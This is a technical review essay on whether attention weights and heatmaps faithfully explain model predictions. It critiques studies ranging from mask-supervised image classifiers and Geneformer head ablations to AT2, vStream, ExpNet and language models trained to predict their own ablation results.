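| CAMAL compared with | Removal (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
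|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |
| Prior | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |

The paper's headline gain of more than 35% is over Prior. The gain over ordinary training, which is the relevant measure of whether supervision helps at all, is much smaller. The figures suggest that Prior's heatmaps were less faithful than those of unsupervised models, so supervision towards poor regions can evidently do harm. If CAMAL's scores were similar in both comparisons, Prior's removal area was roughly 40% larger than that of ordinary training and its insertion area about 20% smaller.

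The tests don't show how the improvement came about. Supervision might have made the models rely more on the object, or it might have moved the heatmap onto an object they already relied on. The tests removed pixels in the order given by each model's own heatmap, so both the order and the model differed between the curves. Removing the same pixels for both models, such as everything inside the mask, would distinguish the two explanations, but Hundal and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also tested only one image per class in each round, and black patches are unlike anything in normal training images.

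Accuracy is little help in deciding between these explanations. CAMAL was often more accurate than ordinary training, by as much as 12 percentage points for one network on the ultrasound scans, though it was less accurate for a vision transformer on pets (84.0% against 86.6%). But it beat Prior in only about half of their comparisons. Where the heatmap falls evidently has little to do with how well these models classify. On flowers, the vision transformer trained with Prior scored 94.2% and the one trained with CAMAL 92.5%, although their heatmaps overlapped with the flowers by 10.1% and 80.7% respectively.

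### Heatmaps that move further than the model

To find out whether reliance changes, an experimenter needs to know what else the model could be using. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that predicted the label. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They could then measure a trained model's accuracy on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone.

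The study compared two ways of using the object masks. One adds a loss that pushes the model's gradient heatmap onto the object or penalises heat elsewhere. The other adds no heatmap loss, but also trains the model on images with everything except the object masked out. All the heatmaps come from gradients or other attribution methods, even for the vision transformer, so the results apply to attention weights only by analogy.

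Training on the heatmap increased the share of heat on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. It raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, and had a small, inconsistent effect on reliance on the shortcut. Training on masked images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and most clearly shifted reliance from the shortcut to the clothing, but it improved the heatmaps less. It worked best for the corner square and strongly predictive backgrounds, which masking removes, and less well for the colour cast, which also tints the clothing.

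The gains in plausibility also depended on how Dembinsky and colleagues drew the heatmap, and were largest for methods based on gradients, which the loss had constrained. Heatmaps made by covering parts of the image and observing the effect on the output showed smaller and less consistent improvements. This is what one would expect if training had changed the gradients more than it changed the model's dependence on each region.

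Faithfulness did not reliably improve either. Dembinsky and colleagues tested it by perturbing image regions in the order given by each heatmap. One convolutional network, trained with a strongly predictive coloured square in the corner and a combination of losses, became more accurate without this shortcut, relied more on the clothing, and had more convincing heatmaps. Yet its faithfulness scores fell for every type of heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmap had moved further towards the clothing than the model's behaviour had. The baseline trained without masks had scored well on faithfulness because its heatmaps correctly highlighted the coloured square.

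## Attention that carries information the prediction does not use

In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training on object masks changed the heatmaps more than it changed the models' behaviour. A similar mismatch can arise in ordinary training, where the attention weights may match something real, such as which genes regulate which, while the model bases its predictions on something else.

To test whether attention carries information that the prediction does not use, researchers first compare the attention weights with a structure they know from elsewhere. They then remove the attention and check whether the prediction gets worse. If the weights match the structure but the prediction does not get worse, the attention correlates with something meaningful without explaining the output. An expert could not detect this from the heatmap alone, because it highlights exactly what they would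 hope to see. The conclusion depends heavily on which outcome the researchers measure after removing the attention.

### Weights that find informative hidden states

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) provides the best early evidence that attention learns to favour informative representations. Using Jain and Wallace's tasks, the researchers tested whether the hidden states with the largest attention weights also have the most mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

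Mutual information is calculated over a collection of examples, so the researchers pooled their texts. They took the hidden state with the largest attention weight from every text, sorted these vectors into 50 to 200 clusters, and calculated how much knowing a vector's cluster reduces uncertainty about the output. They did the same for the second-largest weight, the third, and so on. They then compared the ranking by attention weight with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts errors near the top more heavily.

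Averaged over all datasets and encoders, τ was 0.80 for additive scoring and 0.45 for dot-product scoring. A BiLSTM with additive attention reached 0.92. The ordering became unreliable when the weights were close together.

To find out which component produced this agreement, Wen and colleagues retrained parts of the BiLSTM models separately. When they kept the hidden states and trained a new attention layer from scratch, τ stayed the same or rose slightly on all 11 datasets. When they fixed the attention weights and trained a new encoder and final layer, τ fell on every dataset, by 0.07 on SNLI and by 1.70 on the simplest question-answering task. Since τ cannot exceed 1, a fall of 1.70 leaves it below zero, which means that states with larger weights now tended to be less informative. The attention layer had therefore learned to find informative states, but the encoder did not reliably move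 information to where the fixed weights were large.

This falls short of faithfulness, partly because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, they linked the output to the hidden states and not to the model's actual inputs. They also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss. The adversaries' attention maps differed substantially from the originals, but τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is robust. However, two maps that highlight different words can't both be right about which words mattered. Both pass this test because an adversary's encoder can move information into whichever hidden states its attention falls on.

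Some of the agreement also follows from the architecture, because the output depends on a weighted average of the hidden states. A state with 90% of the weight nearly determines that average, so it will tend to have high mutual information with the output. Mutual information shows only that a state contains information about the output, so testing whether the model needs that state requires removing it.

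### Gene networks in attention maps

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most extensive study to take both steps. It examines scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Each token represents a gene. Researchers have used the attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other, and have drawn networks of gene regulation from these weights.

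Most of the results are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Attention matched known biology in some tests but not others. In the larger version of Geneformer, which has 18 layers of 18 heads, attention identified pairs of proteins known to interact best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.64. It identified known regulatory pairs best in a late layer, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for a simple correlation between the two genes' activity. But in a comparison of scGPT with a smaller Geneformer, attention in both models recovered regulatory pairs at close to chance (0.44 to 0.55).

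Kendiukhov then tested whether the weights help predict what happens when a gene is switched off, using data from experiments that silenced genes one at a time. For each silenced gene, a score ranked the other genes, and the AUROC measured how well this ranking placed the genes whose activity changed above the rest.

| Score used to rank the genes | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
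| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mean activity | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Share of cells with no reading for the gene | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The last three scores ignore which gene was silenced, so they produce the same ranking every time and contain no information about regulation. They still beat attention easily, because some genes' activity changes more readily than others'. When Kendiukhov combined the three gene-level scores, the AUROC rose to 0.895 in leukaemia cells and 0.942 in retinal cells. Adding attention changed these figures by −0.0004 and +0.0001. The leukaemia data alone contain about 560,000 gene pairs, so a lack of statistical power can't explain such tiny differences.

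Attention did better than correlation in the retinal cells. Kendiukhov attributes this to attention being a better stand-in for the gene-level properties, which would explain the result without attention having captured regulation. The finding that attention added no value supports this explanation. In a third dataset, where the experiments activated genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

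How much regulatory signal the attention weights contain depends on what the analysis controls for. Controlling for the similarity between two genes' activity left 97% of the association between attention and known regulation intact. In a separate analysis, controlling for statistics of each gene's own activity removed about 76% of the signal above chance.

The results so far concern predicting the outcomes of experiments, but Geneformer was trained to fill in missing genes. An attention map could faithfully explain how it fills them in without revealing anything new about living cells. Ablation can test whether the model uses its regulatory attention.

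### Zeroing the regulatory heads

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recovered known regulatory pairs, set the outputs of the best ones to zero, and recalculated the AUROC for silenced genes, which was 0.704 before any heads were zeroed. The table shows how far it fell, with random heads for comparison.

| Heads zeroed | Fall, "regulatory" heads | Fall, random heads |
|---|---|---|
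| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Zeroing regulatory heads caused no statistically significant fall. Zeroing 10 or 20 random heads did, and Kendiukhov infers that regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But zeroing 50 random heads had almost no effect (last row), which is evidence against this inference. The effect of zeroing random heads evidently depended more on which heads were drawn than on how many.

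A null result could also mean that the intervention did nothing. Kendiukhov checked this for two other kinds of ablation, which replaced attention with uniform weights in selected heads or zeroed the feedforward networks of selected layers. Kendiukhov compared the model's hidden states and final outputs in 2,000 cells with and without each intervention. All six interventions changed the hidden states, with maximum cosine distances between 0.023 and 0.190 (0 means the vector's direction is unchanged). Making attention uniform in the ten best regulatory heads changed the final outputs 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the interventions worked and that the lack of an effect on the AUROC reflects real redundancy.

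This conclusion has a problem, because the AUROC after each ablation was again calculated from attention weights, now those of the ablated model, and not from Geneformer's predictions. The starting value of 0.704 is the score for layer 13's attention map, so the later values were probably read from that map too. If so, no change later in the network could have affected them. The results fit this reading closely. Zeroing every head in layer 14, or the feedforward networks of layers 13 to 15, did not change the AUROC at all, whereas zeroing the feedforward network of layer 8 lowered it by 0.005.

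The ablation therefore shows that one attention map barely depends on the regulatory heads, but it does not show the same for the model's output. The check on the interventions suggests the opposite, since flattening regulatory heads changed Geneformer's own outputs far more than flattening random ones. The study provides strong evidence that these weights add nothing to a forecast of gene silencing, but it leaves open whether Geneformer relies on them for its own task.

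Kendiukhov notes as a further limitation that no known regulatory circuit was available to confirm that the method would detect one. The ablations also covered only Geneformer, because scGPT has no simple way to switch off individual heads.

### One detector, two kinds of fake voice

The same attention mechanism can track what a model uses on one kind of input but not on another. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied MOSAIC, a fake-voice detector that has to recognise both synthetic speech and replays, which are recordings of a real person played through a loudspeaker.

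MOSAIC passes each recording through WavLM, a pretrained speech model, and takes one summary vector from each of 13 layers. Six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in vocal fold vibration, act as queries and attend to the 13 vectors. Each weight is the share of attention that one group gives to one layer. The classifier receives the attention output and a plain average of the 13 vectors.

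The resulting map looks trustworthy. It concentrates on layers 6 to 8, in line with earlier studies that found traces of fake speech in WavLM's lower and middle layers. It was also very stable when Won recomputed it from 200 random resamples of the recordings. The versions had an average rank correlation of 0.993, and the largest weight was always in the same place. Won did not retrain the model with other random seeds, so this measures stability for only one trained model.

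Won then zeroed the keys and values of one layer at a time and measured the rise in the detector's error rate. For replays, zeroing layers with more attention caused larger rises, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates are rough because there are only 13 layers, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.1 to 0.87 for replays and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech.

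Zeroing the whole attended result gave a similar contrast. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replays but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. Won suggests that WavLM already represents the flaws in synthetic speech, so the hand-designed measurements mostly add noise there, but that it suppresses the acoustic traces of a loudspeaker or room that reveal a replay. Won concludes that the map for synthetic speech is a by-product with no relation to the decision.

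That conclusion is too strong. If the classifier had ignored the attended result, zeroing it would have left the error rate unchanged. But the error on the hardest type of synthetic speech fell from 8.95% to 6.30%, so the classifier does use this information, and using it raises the error. The layer-by-layer test has the same weakness. Removing a layer that makes the classifier less accurate lowers the error rate, so the correlation treats that layer as less important than one with no influence. Measuring how far each recording's score moves, in either direction, would be a better test of influence.

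The removal was also incomplete. A layer with a zero key gets an attention score of 0, so the softmax still gives it some weight, and that weight now multiplies a zero vector. Won also points out that neighbouring layers contain overlapping information, so the result for synthetic speech may come from an insensitive test rather than unfaithful attention. These problems cast less doubt on the positive result for replays, which appeared despite them.

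### Predicting a model's behaviour without causing it

An attention pattern that fails an ablation test may still help predict a model's behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used attention to predict how models would treat inputs unlike any in their training data.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every string in the training data either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a model could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. To tell which rule each model had learned, they tested it on strings like "))((", which a counting model accepts and a nesting model rejects. All the models classified strings like those in the training data almost perfectly, but their answers on the test strings differed.

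In some heads, the attention weights separated offending positions, where more brackets have closed than opened so far, from other positions. One offending position is enough to show that a string is not properly nested. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one such head rejected most of the unseen strings. Of the models that rejected most of the unseen strings, 68% had such a head.

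The number of layers and the strength of regularisation in training predicted the rule even better than the heads did, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.85. But this advantage depended on having data from other models with the same settings. When the settings were new, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for predictions from the settings and 0.73 for predictions from the heads.

Li and colleagues then replaced the attention in every head with uniform weights. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to offending positions, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Sign-matching heads attend to offending positions only if the whole string has too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the rest. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, yet models with these heads followed it more after the ablation.

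This reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the unseen strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts above, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on the two kinds of string. However, heads classified on the unseen strings also predicted the rule well, so a pattern can predict a behaviour that it suppresses.

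Suppose a model rejects any string that scores above 1. In models that have learned to track nesting depth, a feedforward layer adds 2 to the score of a badly nested string and a sign-matching head subtracts 0.5, giving 1.5. Models that only count brackets have neither component and give the string a score of 0. The head occurs only in models that reject the string, so its presence predicts rejection perfectly. Yet without the head's contribution, the score would be 2 and the model would still reject the string. The model's record of nesting depth produces both the attention pattern and, through the feedforward layer, the rejection.

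A second experiment shows more clearly that attention can match a structure the output doesn't need. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", from the main clause, but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". In 59 of the models, at least one early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. These models were more likely to form questions correctly from unseen sentences. But replacing those heads' attention with uniform or average attention changed accuracy on unseen sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The experiment didn't produce the reversal found with brackets, so Li and colleagues describe that reversal as proof that such cases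 exist, not as a general result.

The bracket experiment also shows why a null result on familiar inputs is weak evidence. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unseen ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but fail on unusual ones.

An engineer can use a violation-detecting head to infer which rule a model probably follows in general, which helps in anticipating failures. But the attention map still doesn't explain a single decision, because it doesn't reveal which brackets led the model to reject a particular string.

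### Attention sinks

Tokens with large attention weights may not be meaningful. Language models often give much of a head's attention to a token with little content, such as the first token of a text or a punctuation mark. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The separators that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in BERT behave this way, and they have large weights but short value vectors.

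An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so the head can't give every token zero weight, even when nothing in the text is relevant. It can instead put most of its weight on a token, called a sink, whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a sink with a value of 0 gets 95% of the attention and the other tokens, whose values average 2, share the remaining 5%. The head's output is then 0.1, so it contributes very little.

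Different ablations of such a head give very different results. Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, because it was zero already. Removing the sink's weight and renormalising the rest raises the output from 0.1 to 2, and uniform attention over a long text has nearly the same effect. The uniform-attention tests of Geneformer and the bracket models should therefore be read with caution, because flattening a head's attention removes a pattern but can also sharply increase the output of a head that had contributed almost nothing.

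### Removing whole attention layers

Engineers often remove parts of a language model to make it run more efficiently, and they can remove some attention layers with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing eight attention layers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight feedforward layers lowered it to 0.534. If a model does equally well without a layer, the attention maps in that layer can't be necessary for its accuracy, however meaningful they look.

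Tropeano and colleagues asked whether accuracy fully measures the effect of removing attention layers. They removed up to 16 layers, one at a time, from each of five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least. These were mostly later layers, as measured by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output.

In Llama-2, removing 8 of the 32 attention layers changed accuracy by less than 0.03 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 0.623 to 0.717. Some of these results don't show that the layers were unnecessary. On SST-2, a two-class sentiment task, the complete model's accuracy was 0.494, no better than chance, so removing layers could not make its predictions meaningfully worse.

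Tropeano and colleagues then tested the faithfulness of two standard explanation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, before and after the removals. Both methods score tokens by altering the input many times and observing how the output changes, so the results do not concern attention weights. The researchers measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the highest-scoring 10 to 50% of tokens. The explanations often became less faithful as layers were removed, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same. The models' confidence also often matched their accuracy less closely.

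These two effects are hard to separate. Removing the important tokens can lower a model's confidence in an answer by up to 0.95 if it starts at 0.95, but by no more than 0.60 if it starts at 0.60. A pruned model that is only less confident may therefore seem to have less faithful explanations, even if it relies on the same tokens as before. Either way, a model can keep its accuracy while its responses to missing tokens change, so stable accuracy after an ablation does not prove that the attention had no influence on the output.

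## Training an explainer on attention weights

Combining the attention maps of two heads can reveal an important input that neither map highlights. The head described earlier gives 0.90 of its attention to a separator, 0.05 to an important noun and the remaining 0.05 to 18 irrelevant tokens. Suppose a second head also gives the separator 0.90 but gives the noun none and spreads the other 0.10 over the irrelevant tokens. Both maps highlight the separator, and so does their average. Subtracting the second map from the first leaves 0 for the separator, 0.05 for the noun and about −0.003 for each irrelevant token, so the noun has the highest value.

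A language model can have a thousand heads, so nobody is likely to find such a combination by looking at heatmaps, but a learned explainer can find it by fitting. The question then becomes whether one can compute importance scores from attention weights, rather than whether the weights are themselves importance scores. The meaning of the computed scores depends on what the explainer learns to predict, and researchers have chosen quite different targets.

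### How AT2 works

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained an explainer to predict the effects of ablations. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), scores parts of a prompt, called sources, by how much a language model's response depends on them. A source can be a token, a sentence or a passage, and it counts as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to generate the same response.

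Training has five steps:

1. Collect examples, each with a prompt and the model's response to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000, with single tokens as sources and one sentence of the response at a time as the text to explain.
2. Remove each source with probability 1/2, by masking its tokens so that no head in any layer can attend to them. Repeat this with 32 random selections per example.
3. After each ablation, measure the probability p of the original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
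4. From the run without ablations, record aₕ(s), the attention that head h gives to source s. This is the sum over the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response.
5. Fit one coefficient θₕ for each head.

The coefficients turn attention into a score for each source, and the scores of the sources that remain after an ablation add up to a prediction:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕaₕ(s)

prediction = Σ score(s), summed over the remaining sources

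The fitting procedure searches for coefficients that maximise the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the measured log-odds within each example. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the scores indicate which removals would lower the probability more, but not by how much.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its explainer has 1,024 coefficients, one per head, which stay the same for every text. To score a new response, the explainer multiplies the attention weights by these coefficients and adds up the results, with no further ablations. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, or runs of the model over a text. Running 32 ablations on every new response instead would take the same number of passes after about 2,000 responses.

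### Results against direct ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. The top-5 drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when they remove the five highest-scoring sources, much like the comprehensiveness measure described earlier. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whole sets of sources, using the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of new random ablations.

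"Learning to Attribute with Attention" compares AT2 with three alternatives. One averages the attention weights over all heads. Another uses the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to each token. The third, which takes the most computation, fits a separate linear model to each text, using 32 to 256 ablations of it. Because this model is fitted to the measured effects of removing parts of the same text, the paper treats it as a rough upper limit on AT2's performance.

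The tests covered news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the sources included sentences or tokens of that reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and gradients, and about as well as the per-example models, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly.

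One example shows why averaging across heads can fail. Phi-3.5-mini read a football report and stated that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging counts all heads equally, and it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and the per-example model with 256 ablations both gave high scores to words related to the statement.

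The coefficients also carried over to other texts. AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions as with those learned from the task under test. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for whole sentences. The heads useful for attribution must therefore be much the same across these tasks.

Scoring a response took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the explainer had to recompute attention weights that the software had not stored. Scoring was more than eight times as fast as the backward pass needed to compute a gradient.

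Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. Each question in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, needs two passages and comes with several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than keeping those chosen by plain averaging or by a per-example model with 32 ablations. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful method should give a high score to an irrelevant passage that misleads the model, and keeping that passage would make the answer worse.

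### Either sentence or both

AT2 captures only first-order effects, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It gives each source one score and adds the scores, so it cannot represent cases where the effect of removing one source depends on whether another is present.

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, and either one is enough for the model to answer correctly. The probability of the answer is 0.9 if at least one sentence remains and 0.1 if neither does. Over the four possible ablations, the best additive fit gives each sentence a score of 0.4. (I.e. the average probability is 0.9 with the sentence and 0.5 without it.)

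Now suppose the model needs both sentences, so the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. The average is then 0.5 with a given sentence and 0.1 without it. Each sentence again scores 0.4, even though deleting one sentence has no effect in the first case and lowers the probability by 0.8 in the second. Leave-one-out importance distinguishes the two cases, but it scores both sentences zero in the first, as it usually does with redundant evidence. AT2 still gives each redundant sentence a positive score, because its random ablations often remove the other one too.

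The per-example models also add up their scores and have the same limitation. AT2 matches them, which shows that its scores are close to the best additive ones, but even those may poorly explain an answer that combines several facts.

A second limit is that a model computes its attention weights before it selects the next word. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. Removing the evidence for "dog" would make "cat" more likely, so that evidence should get a negative score when the output is "cat" and a positive one when it is "dog". But the attention weights for that word are the same in either case, so for a one-word response AT2 has to give that evidence the same score.

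### Image regions in reasoning models

Ablation requires especially heavy computation when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning about an image and we want to know which part of the image each step depends on. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted AT2's approach to this problem with vStream, a system that scores image regions while the model is still reasoning. They tested it on four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mathematical diagrams, science questions, documents, everyday photographs, and charts and web pages to reproduce in code.

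The system first uses features from DINOv3, a separate vision model, to group image patches into regions, typically between 16 and 128. For each reasoning step and region, it then averages each head's attention from the step's words to the region's patches. This gives one feature per head, or 1,152 in one of the models. The target is how much the step's log-probability falls when the model can't attend to the region. As in AT2, Kang and colleagues fitted one coefficient per head, using 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 examples.

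The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP traces the output back through the network layer by layer, and TAM is another method that uses the model's internal activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
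| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The results on the other three models were similar, with an average LDS of 0.70 for vStream. Its main advantage over AttnLRP and TAM is thus speed, but vStream is also much more accurate than average attention. Assuming natural logarithms, blocking the five regions that vStream ranks highest makes a reasoning step about 2.7 times less likely, compared with 1.3 times for the five that average attention ranks highest.

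Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than near zero, probably because they are all positive and so correctly predict that blocking more regions does more damage. Average attention, at 0.40, is therefore only slightly better than having no information about the regions.

Kang and colleagues also compared vStream with direct ablation, which measures the effects instead of predicting them. Averaged over all models and tasks, direct ablation had an LDS of 0.72 and took 150 milliseconds per token, while vStream had an LDS of 0.70 and took 2.1 milliseconds. If the effects of separate regions added up, direct ablation should have scored close to 1. The shortfall probably comes from interactions between regions, and if so, no method that gives each region one score and adds the scores up can avoid all of it. Giving the explainer more parameters hardly helped. A small neural network with about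 295,000 parameters explained 67% of the variance in ablation effects, compared with 65% for the linear version.

As Kang and colleagues describe it, TAM multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, the correction that Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis of BERT suggests. This fixed formula raised the LDS from 0.40 to 0.69 without any training on ablations. TAM also weights later layers more heavily, so the value vectors may not account for all of the gain. But vStream reached the same accuracy without using the value vectors, so its coefficients must make up for much of what the attention weights leave out.

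It is less clear how long the one-time training takes. The paper reports about 4.5 hours on one GPU for the 2,000 examples, but elsewhere estimates two to four hours for only 500. Each model also needs its own explainer, and dividing an image into regions adds about 45 milliseconds per image.

The coefficients for images transferred less well between tasks than AT2's did for text. On Qwen3-VL, an explainer trained only on math problems had an LDS of 0.72 on math problems but 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the LDS on documents to 0.74. An explainer trained without medical images still reached 0.67 on radiology scans, compared with 0.41 for average attention.

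Kang and colleagues followed the explainer's scores from one reasoning step to the next and found that the important regions shifted more in failed attempts than in successful ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model keeps changing how it interprets the visual evidence. However, they trained the explainer only on examples that the model answered correctly, and its predictions became less accurate about 20% of the way through failed attempts. Some of the apparent shifts may therefore be errors in the scores. Running direct ablations on a sample of failed attempts would show how much.

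### ExpNet and human rationales

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a small network, ExpNet, to convert BERT's attention weights into importance scores, but it takes the correct scores from human rationales instead of ablations. ExpNet therefore learns which words people would mark as reasons for a label, and its accuracy on that task measures plausibility.

BERT puts a special classification token at the start of each text and bases its prediction on the final layer's vector for this token. For every word or part of a word, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, twelve from the classification token to the word, one for each head, and twelve in the other direction. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these weights into a probability that a person would mark the word. The network has 417 parameters, and BERT stays frozen.

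People marked the rationales in HateXplain, a set of social media posts. For SST-2 (sentiment) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), Mihaila had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark them in the training texts. Each test used a task that ExpNet had not trained on. The F1 score compares the words the method marked with those the annotators marked.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
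|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of the 12 non-random baselines | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet comes first on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it because Mihaila made each non-random baseline mark a fixed number of words per text, such as 15 on CoLA, while ExpNet could vary the number. This may be why random marking, which also varies the number, beat all twelve non-random baselines on CoLA. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the words, and by that measure some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

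It is also unclear how independent the test annotations were. According to the main text, two people annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified a subset of rationales that a language model had generated. If the appendix is correct, the tests would partly measure how well ExpNet had learned to choose rationales as Claude does.

Another experiment clearly shows the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Mihaila trained versions of ExpNet on only half of the attention weights. On HateXplain, the version that saw only the weights from each word to the classification token had an F1 of 0.503, higher than the full ExpNet's 0.473. Mihaila suggests that offensive words directly influence the classification through these weights. But in the last layer, these weights can't affect the prediction, because a word's attention to the classification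 token changes only that word's own output vector, and the classifier uses only the classification token's output vector.

The weights can still help predict what people mark, because BERT computes them from vectors that contain information about each word. But a method that works best with weights that cannot affect the prediction does not measure what the prediction depends on.

Mihaila defends the choice of target by noting that unnatural inputs and redundancy cause problems for faithfulness tests. Those problems are reasons to interpret ablations carefully, but they don't make agreement with annotators a substitute for them. If a BERT classifier had learned to detect hate speech from some irrelevant quirk of the posts, an explainer trained to find the words people object to would tend to hide the fault. The paper's limitations section describes the outputs as aligned with annotators'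 reasoning and not as ground truth.

### Language models that report their own ablations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also trained an explainer to predict ablation effects, but did not give it attention weights as input. Their explainer is a language model that reads a question about an ablation and answers in words.

The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and added a hint such as "Hint: B" that named a random option. They then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, to what. They adjusted the prompt so that the hint changed the answer in about half the cases. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B learned to predict both results from the question and the hint. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

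| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Both parts right | Whether the answer changes (F1) | What the answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% | 35.3% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour very poorly. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers changed. Training corrected most of this error, and the trained Qwen3-8B did much better than the trained Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations and can learn to use that access to explain them.

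The result has a simpler explanation, though. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Its answer will usually match because it has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes. The copy doesn't need to inspect how the hint affected the original computation. Llama has to learn from examples how Qwen's knowledge and mistakes differ from its own. Li and colleagues note that the input-ablation task resembles earlier work on whether models can predict their own outputs. A harder test would first train Llama to imitate Qwen3-8B's answers to questions without hints, and then compare the two explainers.

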